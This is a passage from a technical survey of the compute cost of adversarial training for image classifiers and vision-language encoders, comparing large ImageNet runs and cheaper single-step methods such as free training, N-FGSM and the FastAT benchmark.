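Better network designs gave another large gain. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with one step for 100 epochs reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. A ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, reached 44.4% after being trained with one step for 110 epochs in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. The two networks have similar numbers of weights, and the ConvNeXt-T took only about a fifth more compute to train.

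Larger networks and longer training runs then raised the record. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trained a Base-size vision transformer, ViT-B/16, for 300 epochs in batches of 4,096 images. With two attack steps, the model reached 53.5%. In 2023, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps. Their Swin-B reached 56.2%, and the larger Swin-L reached 59.6%.

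### Starting from pretrained weights

Most of these runs started from random weights. Singh and colleagues instead started from networks that had already been trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. Such a network isn't robust, but it can already recognise the objects, so adversarial training doesn't have to teach recognition and robustness at once.

They measured the effect of each change on a ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, which replaces the network's coarse first layer with two small convolutional layers. The last column counts only adversarial training:

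| Training | Epochs | Attack steps | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Forward-pass equivalents per training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random cropping only | 50 | 2 | 37.6% | 350 |
| Pretrained start | 50 | 2 | 42.2% | 350 |
| Pretrained start, heavy augmentation | 50 | 2 | 47.5% | 350 |
| The same, trained for longer | 300 | 2 | 49.5% | 2,100 |
| The same, with a third step | 300 | 3 | 50.2% | 2,700 |

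The first two changes added 9.9 points without any additional adversarial training. Making the run six times as long added another 2.0.

Heavy augmentation means strongly distorting the training images and blending pairs of them. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* had found that this hurt and recommended only mild changes, such as flips, crops and colour shifts. Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights. Starting from pretrained weights made it possible, but heavy augmentation didn't help every network. A small vision transformer with a ConvStem fell from 44.3% to 44.0% when they added it in a 50-epoch run.

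The saving is smaller if all the ordinary training is counted. Ordinary ImageNet weights were publicly available, but not for the ConvStem versions, so Singh and colleagues first gave the small networks another 100 epochs of ordinary training. This took the equivalent of 300 forward passes per image, almost as much as the 350 in a 50-epoch adversarial run, and their comparison of training compute leaves it out.

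The same idea works for larger perturbation budgets. Their ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2% after only 25 epochs of fine-tuning at 8/255, compared with 28.7% for an XCiT-L, a large vision transformer trained from scratch at that budget.

Singh and colleagues ran each job on eight A100 GPUs, and their whole study, which covered dozens of networks, took around 20,000 GPU-hours. Xie and colleagues had used 11,520 GPU-hours on slower chips for their two baseline runs alone.

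### AdvXL's low-resolution schedule

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. At that scale, even three attack steps at full resolution would take too much compute. Their method, AdvXL, does most of the training on very small images with a weaker attack, then briefly switches to full-size images and a stronger attack.

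Web images have captions instead of ImageNet labels, so AdvXL uses the text encoder of a CLIP model. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. The attack changes the image so that it matches its caption less well. AdvXL keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to match them anyway.

The largest network, a ViT-g/14, has just over a billion weights and divides images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The last three columns are estimates from its number of weights and patches:

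| Stage | Images processed | Image side (pixels) | Attack steps | Multiply-adds per forward pass (billions) | Training FLOPs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 84 | 2 | 38 | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 2 | 38.4 million | 224 | 3 | 267 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 6% |
| 3 | 6.4 million | 336 | 3 | 621 | 0.7 × 10²⁰ | 2% |

An 84-pixel image has 36 patches, compared with 256 at 224 pixels, so each forward pass takes about a seventh of the compute. Using two steps instead of three saves another 22%. Together, these changes reduce the compute per image in the first stage by a factor of about nine. The second stage processes as many images as 30 epochs of ImageNet-1k, and the third as many as 5 epochs.

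Wang, Li and colleagues say that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute. That factor is right if full resolution means 336 pixels. At 224 pixels, the resolution of nearly all earlier runs, it is about 8.

They tested the shortcuts on a much smaller network, a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-1k. Robust accuracy here is under 20-step PGD, and every run includes the final full-resolution stage:

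| Images in the first stage | First-stage compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 pixels, one large block of patches kept | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 224 pixels, random quarter of patches kept | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

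Shrinking an image preserved more useful information than removing parts of it. With 112-pixel images, using one, two or three attack steps in the first stage changed the final result by no more than 0.1 points. The final stage was essential, as the network trained on 112-pixel images reached only 39.3% without it.

The small-scale test also suggests that shrinking images made the model from the record run less robust. In that test, shrinking images to 96 pixels lowered the robust accuracy of a ViT-B/16 by 4.6 points. An image of that size has 36 patches for the ViT-B/16, the same number as an 84-pixel image has for the ViT-g/14. The loss may be smaller for a billion-weight network with far more data, but measuring it would have required the compute-heavy run that the method was designed to avoid.

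AdvXL's final, full-resolution stage takes little compute only in comparison with a very long first stage. The default ViT-B/16 schedule processes 256 million small images and 38.4 million full-size ones, and the full-resolution stage takes slightly more than half the compute. A group that trains only on ImageNet-1k would therefore save much less.

### The runs on one scale

The FLOPs in the last column are estimates from the same product of factors as before, with multiplications and additions counted separately. The passes per image come from the 2K+3 count, or 4 for Kurakin and colleagues, who attacked only half of each batch. The estimates leave out ordinary pretraining:

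| Year | Trained by | Network | Hardware and time | Attack steps | Budget | Robust accuracy | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3 | 50 machines | 1 | up to 16/255 | 1.5% | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2018 | Kannan and colleagues | Inception v3 | 53 P100s, 6 days | several | up to 16/255 | 27.9%, disputed | – |
| 2018 | Xie and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 128 V100s, 38 hours | 30 | 16/255 | 49.7% | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
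| 2018 | Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 128 V100s, 52 hours | 30 | 16/255 | 52.5% | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 2020 | Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | 3 | 4/255 | 33.2% | 0.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2022 | *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* | ViT-B/16 | – | 2 | 4/255 | 53.5% | 0.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2023 | Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | – | 3 | 4/255 | 59.6% | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2023 | Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 8 A100s | 3 | 4/255 | 56.3% | 0.9 × 10²⁰ |
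| 2024 | Wang, Li and colleagues | ViT-g/14 | – | 2, then 3 | 4/255 | 71.0% | 3.0 × 10²¹ |

The accuracies from 2020 onwards measure robustness to AutoAttack. The earlier ones measure robustness to targeted iterative attacks at 16/255, with ten steps for the two ResNets from 2018, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

The recorded times for the ResNet-101 are a check on the method. Dividing 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by 4,864 GPU-hours gives 8 trillion FLOPs per second for each V100, about half the chip's peak of 15.7 trillion for 32-bit arithmetic. That utilisation is well within the range that Epoch AI measured.

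Training Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 took about twice as much compute as training Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B five years later. It took nearly as much as training Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, even though the Swin-L needs three times as much arithmetic per forward pass and processed 2.7 times as many images. The ResNet-152 needed this much compute because it was trained with 30 attack steps.

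The good result that took the least adversarial training compute is the 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T, which isn't in the table. It reached 47.5% robust accuracy with about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs of adversarial training, less than half as much as Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, and was 14 points more robust. The comparison changes when ordinary training is included, because the extra 100 epochs bring the total to nearly 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the downloaded weights came from a 300-epoch run that took roughly another 10¹⁹.

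The record ViT-g/14 took 12 times as much compute as the Swin-L. Wang, Li and colleagues report the same ratio but give only 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the ViT-g/14. Their figure matches a count that leaves out backward passes and treats a multiplication and an addition as one operation. This lowers all their totals by a factor of 4 to 5, so it hardly affects comparisons within their paper. However, their totals can't be compared directly with those of Bartoldson and colleagues on CIFAR-10. By the count used here, the largest ImageNet run took roughly twice as much compute as the largest CIFAR-10 run.

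### The strongest models in 2025 and 2026

No later ImageNet classifier seems to have exceeded the 71.0% robust accuracy of AdvXL's ViT-g/14, which also classifies 83.9% of clean images correctly. A smaller ViT-H/14 trained in the same way reached 69.8% with about 60% of the compute. Both came from a group at UC Santa Cruz that relied on donated computing, including Google's TPU Research Cloud. The group gives the training time only as "on the order of thousands of TPU/GPU-days".

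AdvXL's lead of 11.4 points over the Swin-L comes from more data as well as more compute, since the Swin-L saw only ImageNet-1k. Some of the group's smaller runs separate the two. These are robust accuracies under 20-step PGD:

| Network | Data beyond ImageNet-1k | Images in the first stage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 54.9% |
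| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

With ImageNet-1k alone, moving from the ViT-L to the much larger ViT-H added 0.2 points and more than tripled the compute. With ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 13 million images, the larger model added 2.2 points. More varied data improved the ViT-L by 1.4 points even when the number of training images stayed the same. Singh and colleagues had found no benefit from ImageNet-21k, but they used it only for ordinary pretraining, so the extra images apparently have to be part of the adversarial training to help.

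The best architecture also depends on scale. When trained on ImageNet-1k alone, a ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than a ViT-B/16, but after training on LAION-400M, a ViT-L/16 was 3.7 points more robust than a ConvNeXt-L.

Several of the other leading models share an origin. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models for l-infinity attacks on RobustBench in February 2025. Seven were ConvNeXt and Swin networks trained with three-step PGD, or were built on the weights of such networks. A few expensive training runs thus account for more than a quarter of these models, and groups that can't afford their own runs can still build on the resulting weights.

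The newest large runs train vision-language encoders, which connect images with text and can supply a chatbot's visual input. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one called ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B at UC Santa Cruz and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They extended the AdvXL schedule, using two attack steps at 112 pixels, three at 224 and four at 336. Cihang Xie, who led the 128-GPU runs in 2018, worked on both this project and AdvXL.

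Earlier robust CLIP models had avoided adversarial training at this scale. TeCoA and FARE take OpenAI's finished CLIP encoder and fine-tune it briefly on attacked ImageNet images. The table gives zero-shot accuracy, meaning that the model chooses the class whose written description best fits the image:

| Encoder | Adversarial training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet at 4/255 | ImageNet-R at 4/255 |
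|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | none | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k | 70.8% | 35.4% | 40.7% |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k | 74.9% | 42.5% | 41.9% |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels | from the start, on DataComp-1B | 74.8% | 60.0% | 81.5% |

ΔCLIP leads on ImageNet even though the other two robust encoders, FARE and TeCoA, had trained on ImageNet images and it hadn't. The gap is even larger on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. But ΔCLIP is a larger network, works at a higher resolution, and had far more data and compute. Wang, Xie and colleagues didn't train a network of the same size with the lower-compute method, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from adversarial training from the start.

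ΔCLIP's 60.0% also can't be ranked directly against AdvXL's 71.0%. The AdvXL network ended its training with 35 epochs' worth of full-size images and had to handle only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while ΔCLIP has to work with any set of written descriptions.

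## Which methods make adversarial training cheaper, and what do they give up?

Most shortcuts reduce the number of passes each image needs, the number of images attacked, or the computation per pass. The best-tested ones use a single-step attack, which cuts training time to between 25% and 40% of that of multi-step PGD training. The resulting networks usually lose some accuracy on clean images or some robustness at larger perturbation budgets, and some of the methods occasionally fail outright.

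| Factor reduced | Method | Largest dataset used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes per image | Free training | ImageNet |
| Passes per image | Single-step training with a random start, N-FGSM | ImageNet |
| Passes per image | Low-rank Householder expansions | MNIST |
| Images attacked | Data pruning | CIFAR-10 |
| Images attacked | Selective attacking | CIFAR-10 |
| Cost per pass | Lower numerical precision, smaller images | ImageNet |
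| Cost per pass | Reusing layer outputs between attack steps | CIFAR-10 |

### Free training

PGD training computes an input gradient at every attack step and throws away the chance to update the weights. Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass for both purposes:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ, which is zero at the start of training.
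2. Run one forward pass and one full backward pass, which together give the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient. Move δ by ε in the direction of the signs of the second, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had m turns, then go to the next batch and keep δ as its starting point.

Each turn takes about 3 units of compute, the same as an ordinary training iteration, because the only extra work is computing the pixel gradient in the lowest layer. The m turns act like m attack steps, except that the network changes between them. To keep total compute constant, the method divides the number of epochs by m.

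On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training and about a seventh of the time that seven-step PGD training took. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 46.8% under 20-step PGD, one point higher than the PGD-trained network, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

More turns make the attack stronger, but they also leave fewer complete runs through the dataset. Shafahi and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 2/255. Each run took less than 50 hours on four P100 GPUs:

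| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.04% | 0.04% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.21% | 36.25% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.45% | 43.40% |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.64% | 41.89% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.12% | 40.00% |

Beyond four replays per batch, both clean and robust accuracy fell. Replaying batches does little harm by itself, at least on small images. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each batch replayed 16 times still gave higher clean accuracy than seven-step PGD training.

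Free training compares less favourably with PGD training on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with two-step PGD reached 36.3% robust accuracy and 64.1% clean accuracy, while free training reached 31.8% and 60.2%. The PGD run took 3.46 times as long, although the number of passes suggests a factor of 2.3. The difference may be because free training loads each batch of images once for every four updates.

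Shafahi and colleagues point out that a larger network can make up the difference. A ResNet-152 with free training reached 36.0% in about 2.4 times the ResNet-50's training time, which is 30% less than two-step PGD training took on the ResNet-50. But once trained, the ResNet-152 needs nearly three times as much arithmetic as the ResNet-50 to classify each image.

### Single-step training with a random start

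Researchers had long dismissed training with FGSM, the one-step attack, because the resulting networks failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a small change made it work. They suspected that free training succeeded mainly because its attack starts from a non-zero perturbation. That perturbation is left over from the previous batch, which contained different images, so there is little reason to expect it to help in any other way.

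The method in "Fast is better than free" draws a random perturbation from within the budget, computes one input gradient there, takes a step of 1.25ε, clips the result to the budget and trains on the perturbed image. This takes 5 units of computation per image, compared with 3 for an iteration of free training, but the method needs far fewer epochs.

On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 for 15 epochs on four RTX 2080 Ti consumer GPUs and reran free training with m = 4 on the same machine. Robust accuracy is under 50-step PGD with ten random restarts:

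| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single-step | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | Single-step | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

The robust accuracies are almost equal, but single-step training lost 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy. It was 4.3 times as fast, partly because only the 12-hour runs, and not the 52-hour runs, used mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. When both methods used mixed precision, the times were 12.1 and 38.8 hours, a ratio of 3.2.

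The rest of the saving comes from the schedule. The 15 epochs used images resized to 160 pixels, then 352, then whole images, and the learning rate rose and fell quickly, a technique from competitions in fast training. Free training ran for the equivalent of 92 epochs. Wong and colleagues tried the same short schedule with free training on ImageNet, but its accuracy dropped. Single-step training therefore has the advantage of working with short schedules, but this part of the saving doesn't come from the attack.

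The CIFAR-10 results separate the two effects better. These are the times to reach 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 on one GPU:

| Training | Original code (minutes) | Fast schedule and mixed precision (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 4,966 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 674 | 17.4 |
| Single-step | – | 6.3 |

The new schedule, the lower precision and a smaller network made PGD training about 280 times faster. Replacing PGD with a single step then made training another 2.8 times faster. Comparing the final 6 minutes with the original 83 hours therefore overstates the benefit of the single step, because the other changes also speed up PGD training.

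Wong and colleagues' own results don't quite support their conclusion that single-step training is as effective as PGD training. In the fast set-up on CIFAR-10, seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the best single-step run reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet they compared their method only with free training. Shafahi and colleagues' two-step PGD network was about 6 points more robust at 4/255 than the single-step network and almost 9 points more accurate on clean images, but it took 174 hours to train, roughly 14 times as long. The two groups' GPUs ran at similar speeds for this job, since free training took 50 hours on Shafahi's machine and 52 on Wong's. For a group with one machine, 30% robust accuracy in 12 hours may still be the better choice.

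### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly. At some point in training, often within a single epoch, robust accuracy under PGD drops to about zero, even on the training images. The network still resists the single-step attack, and its clean accuracy remains high. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and showed how narrow the safe settings are. All of these CIFAR-10 runs used a training budget of 8/255:

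| Starting point of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The best setting and the last one differ only in step size. The number of epochs and the learning rate can also cause the failure.

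The network learns to make the single-step attack fail without becoming robust. The attack relies on the input gradient at one point, so the network can lower its training loss by making that gradient misleading. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi et al., 2022) found that input gradients grew by several orders of magnitude after the collapse. Earlier work had found a sharp peak in the loss along the attack's direction, which a full-sized step passes over. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time, so it finds the adversarial examples that the single step misses.

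The collapse doesn't show up in clean accuracy or training loss, so detecting it requires a multi-step attack during training. Wong and colleagues run this attack on one small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy under attack falls. Ten PGD steps on one batch of 128, once per CIFAR-10 epoch, would add about 1% to the compute. But stopping early only preserves the weights from before the collapse. It gave 38.9% robust accuracy in the run without a random start and 40.4% in the run with the largest step, with clean accuracy around 71% in both, well below a run that never collapses.

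The risk of collapse depends on the perturbation budget and the network as well as the settings. In de Jorge and colleagues' ImageNet runs, even plain FGSM training worked at 4/255 and collapsed only at 6/255. The Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with single-step attacks collapsed at 4/255. Two steps are not always enough to prevent this, since two-step PGD training also collapsed at the larger budgets on CIFAR-10.

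### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

GradAlign prevents the collapse with a second-order term that roughly triples the cost of single-step training. de Jorge and colleagues get a similar effect from random noise. Their method, N-FGSM, trains on

$$x' = x+\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-2\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon]$$

The noise η can be twice as large as the budget, and the method does not clip the result. With a budget of 8/255, a colour value can therefore change by up to 24/255 in training, although the attacker at test time can change it by only 8/255.

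Clipping weakens the attack by cutting back the gradient step. Suppose the random start raises a colour value by 6 on the 0–255 scale and the gradient step adds another 10. Clipping the total of 16 to a budget of 8 leaves only 2 of the gradient step's 10. The resulting change to the image is mostly noise, and the network learns little from it. N-FGSM treats the noise as part of the training image and only the gradient step as the attack, so the step always keeps its full size.

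Larger perturbations alone don't help. Without noise, training collapsed at every step size de Jorge and colleagues tried. With noise of size ε, robust accuracy was 49.7% at a step of 1.25ε but zero at 1.5ε, so a larger step needs more noise. Adding noise also reduced clean accuracy much less than increasing the step did.

N-FGSM makes the perturbations larger and still avoids the collapse, which counts against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation of why a random start works. They had argued that a random start makes the average perturbation smaller, which keeps the attack in a region where the loss is nearly linear. N-FGSM's loss surface ends up as smooth as GradAlign's, which suggests that the noise itself smooths the loss, though nobody has fully explained how.

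On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers, N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness at about a third of the training cost. The standard noise level worked in nearly every setting, with exceptions at the largest budgets, whereas GradAlign needed a new penalty weight for each budget. On ImageNet, the gains were small. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

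| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.72% / 38.21% | 48.50% / 25.86% | 48.55% / 0.08% |
| FGSM with a random start | 56.29% / 36.86% | 50.81% / 25.12% | 47.67% / 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 54.39% / 38.07% | 47.56% / 26.28% | 47.70% / 17.12% |

At the standard budget of 4/255, N-FGSM was 1.2 points more robust than the random start but 3.3 points less accurate on clean images. The training set-up mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Wong and colleagues had reached 30.2% robust accuracy with a random start at the same budget and under the same kind of attack, about 5 points more than the random start achieved here.

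Ten-step PGD training was more robust than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, and its lead grew with the perturbation budget. De Jorge and colleagues say the ten-step attack takes ten times as much compute as N-FGSM's, which is right for the attack alone. For a whole training run, the count is 23 units against 5, or 4.6 times as much.

Other methods also avoid second derivatives. ZeroGrad ignores the smallest entries of the input gradient. In the same comparison, it prevented the collapse when de Jorge and colleagues tuned it separately for each budget and dataset, but it was less robust than N-FGSM at large budgets. A penalty can also help a noise-based method. Adding the extra loss term from GAT, a method that guides the attack with the clean image's output, raised N-FGSM's robust accuracy at 10/255 from 41.6% to 45.0%.

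### Attacking fewer images

Another option is to leave some images out, as Kaufmann and colleagues did when they dropped part of CIFAR-10 after the first few epochs of single-step training. The results, averaged over 30 runs and measured with AutoAttack, show a poor exchange:

| Images dropped | How chosen | Time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.2 | 79.7% | 44.6% |
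| 20% | at random | 25.6 | 73.3% | 39.6% |
| 20% | highest and lowest loss | 26.4 | 70.7% | 37.8% |
| 60% | at random | 16.0 | 64.0% | 33.5% |
| 60% | highest and lowest loss | 16.6 | 50.6% | 25.3% |

Dropping 60% of the images cut training time by about half and lowered robust accuracy by 11 points. Wong and colleagues halved the time of the same kind of training by running fewer epochs, and robust accuracy under PGD fell by only about one point.

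Choosing training images by their loss did worse than choosing them at random. Easy images were essential, although they look redundant. On MNIST, removing 60% of the images by loss left robust accuracy unchanged at about 70%, but runs varied by 7 to 8 percentage points, so a moderate drop in accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

A gentler version keeps every image but attacks only some of them. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each batch with ten-step PGD and train on the rest as clean images. Their better variant prefers images close to a decision boundary, where the score of the correct class barely differs from the score of the strongest wrong class. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they report:

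| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| PGD on every image | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| PGD on a random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| PGD on a quarter near the boundary | 79.32% | 40.25% |

Training took 198.5 minutes instead of 255.6, a reduction by a factor of 1.29, though Ye and colleagues call it nearly twofold. Computation should have fallen by a factor of 2.6. Attacking a quarter of the images takes 5 units of computation per image in the batch instead of 20, and the weight updates add 3.75, for a total of 8.75 instead of 23. Training time probably fell less because the ten steps still run one after another, and a quarter of a batch may leave much of the GPU idle.

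The robustness figures also need a stronger test. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network normally has 0% accuracy under PGD at this budget, so the 11.55% in the first row suggests a weak attack. Ye and colleagues say in their set-up that they evaluate with AutoAttack, but they report no results from it. These experiments don't establish that training only on a chosen quarter is enough, though it may well be.

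### Making each attack step cheaper

Successive PGD steps change the image very little, so most layers of the network receive almost the same input each time. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, exploit this. Before each layer runs, their program compares its new input, a_t, with the input from the previous attack step:

$$\frac{\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|}{\|a_t\|}<\rho$$

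If the relative change is below the threshold ρ, the program skips the layer and reuses its old output. This would normally cut off the gradient, because the old output doesn't depend on the new input. The program therefore passes the gradient backwards through the layer's weights as if the layer had run.

For adversarial training, they start with a threshold of 0.1 and lower it to zero over 200 epochs, so the attacks are approximate at first and become exact by the end. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best clean and robust accuracies nearly matched those of full PGD training with under 30% of the computation. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, when the program was skipping many layers, and recovered as the threshold fell.

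The 30% is a share of layer operations during the attack, not a measured time. A skipped layer still needs its backward multiplication, and the weight update runs in full. If the 30% covers only forward passes, a ten-step run would need 3 units of computation for them, 10 for the attack's backward passes and 3 for the update. The total would be 16 units instead of 23, which saves about 30% of the whole run rather than 70%. Hou and colleagues' method also has to store each layer's last input and output between steps, which ordinary PGD can discard. It is still an open question whether the method saves any time on a GPU.

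*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* removes the search instead of speeding it up. The idea uses a property of ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For a list of values z, the list of absolute values |z| has the same length as z, so it is a mirror image of z. This lets one write

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\frac{z+|z|}{2}=(I-vv^{\top})\,z$$

where v is a direction of length 1 that points along z − |z|. If z = (3, −4), then |z| = (3, 4) and v = (0, −1), and removing the part of z along v leaves (3, 0), as it should. Each ReLU layer thus supplies one direction. Carrying the directions back through the weight matrices gives a handful of directions in pixel space along which the network is especially sensitive, and training penalises the network's response to them.

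On MNIST, removing these directions from an attack reduced its effect by about two thirds. Removing the same number of random directions lowered its success rate only from 28.0% to 25.4%. Training took as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps and about 8.7 times less than 40-step training. The two figures are compatible if the work outside the attack takes about as long as two PGD steps.

The networks matched three-step PGD training for changes with an l2 length of up to 2% of the image's, but matched 40-step training only up to 1.2%.

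### The FastAT Benchmark

Most of these methods come with their own networks, schedules and tests, so their published figures can't be used to rank them. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, every method uses the same network and training settings, and none may use outside data. The network is a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet.

Each run lasts 100 epochs with batches of 128 images. During training, Pan and Yao use a ten-step PGD attack on 1,000 or 2,000 held-out images to select the best version of the network. They then measure its accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack and their own attack, and record training time and peak memory. Every figure is an average over three runs.

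The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, ordered by the result on Tiny-ImageNet. Times on CIFAR-100 are within about 10% of those on CIFAR-10:

| Method | CIFAR-10: time (s) | Robust accuracy | CIFAR-100: robust accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: time (s) | Memory (GB) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 2,605 | 49.99% | 26.64% | 11,463 | 4.61 | 19.88% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 50.49% | 26.90% | 28,573 | 4.56 | 19.77% |
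| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 | 49.89% | 26.29% | 11,200 | 18.57 | 19.55% |
| FGSM-CUAP | 2,706 | 49.55% | 25.85% | 12,099 | 4.60 | 19.19% |
| FGSM-FUAP | 2,928 | 49.73% | 25.95% | 13,112 | 4.60 | 19.10% |
| FGSM-UAP | 2,552 | 49.44% | 25.84% | 10,994 | 4.58 | 18.90% |
| ELLE | 2,943 | 32.46% | 21.21% | 19,270 | 8.85 | 18.81% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 47.77% | 24.86% | 8,163 | 4.56 | 18.79% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 | 48.64% | 26.20% | 10,000 | 6.64 | 18.74% |
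| FGSM-MEP-CS | 2,142 | 45.35% | 24.86% | 10,623 | 21.21 | 18.23% |
| ZeroGrad | 1,924 | 45.94% | 25.00% | 8,219 | 4.56 | 18.15% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 47.99% | 25.37% | 35,944 | 6.76 | 17.87% |
| PGD | 6,954 | 44.33% | 21.44% | 28,575 | 4.47 | 17.04% |
| FGSM with a random start | 1,902 | 43.09% | 21.42% | 8,129 | 4.56 | 16.33% |
| FGSM | 1,996 | 37.28% | 16.62% | 8,109 | 4.56 | 14.87% |
| Free training | 1,979 | 44.34% | 21.76% | 8,293 | 4.57 | 13.51% |
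| SSAT | 2,121 | 38.33% | 18.83% | 9,459 | 4.58 | 11.94% |
| GAT | 2,876 | 49.15% | 22.06% | 14,383 | 6.57 | 11.33% |
| FGSM-PCO | 2,997 | 48.52% | 19.97% | 15,339 | 13.84 | 11.24% |
| NuAT | 2,937 | 50.10% | 14.41% | 15,309 | 6.58 | 10.20% |
| N-AAER | 1,864 | 47.38% | 22.74% | – | – | – |

LIET, a single-step method that removes label information during training, matched the robust accuracy of PGD training with weight averaging on Tiny-ImageNet in 40% of the time. Its lead of 0.11 points is smaller than the variation between runs. It was slightly behind on the two CIFAR datasets. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 44.8% against 48.1% on Tiny-ImageNet and 50.5% against 57.6% on CIFAR-100. No other single-step method reached the robust accuracy of PGD with weight averaging on any of the three datasets, though several beat PGD without weight averaging.

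On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM took 29% as long as PGD with weight averaging. Its robust accuracy was one point lower, and its clean accuracy was almost the same. On CIFAR-10 it matched GradAlign in about a third of the time, which independently confirms the saving that de Jorge and colleagues claimed.

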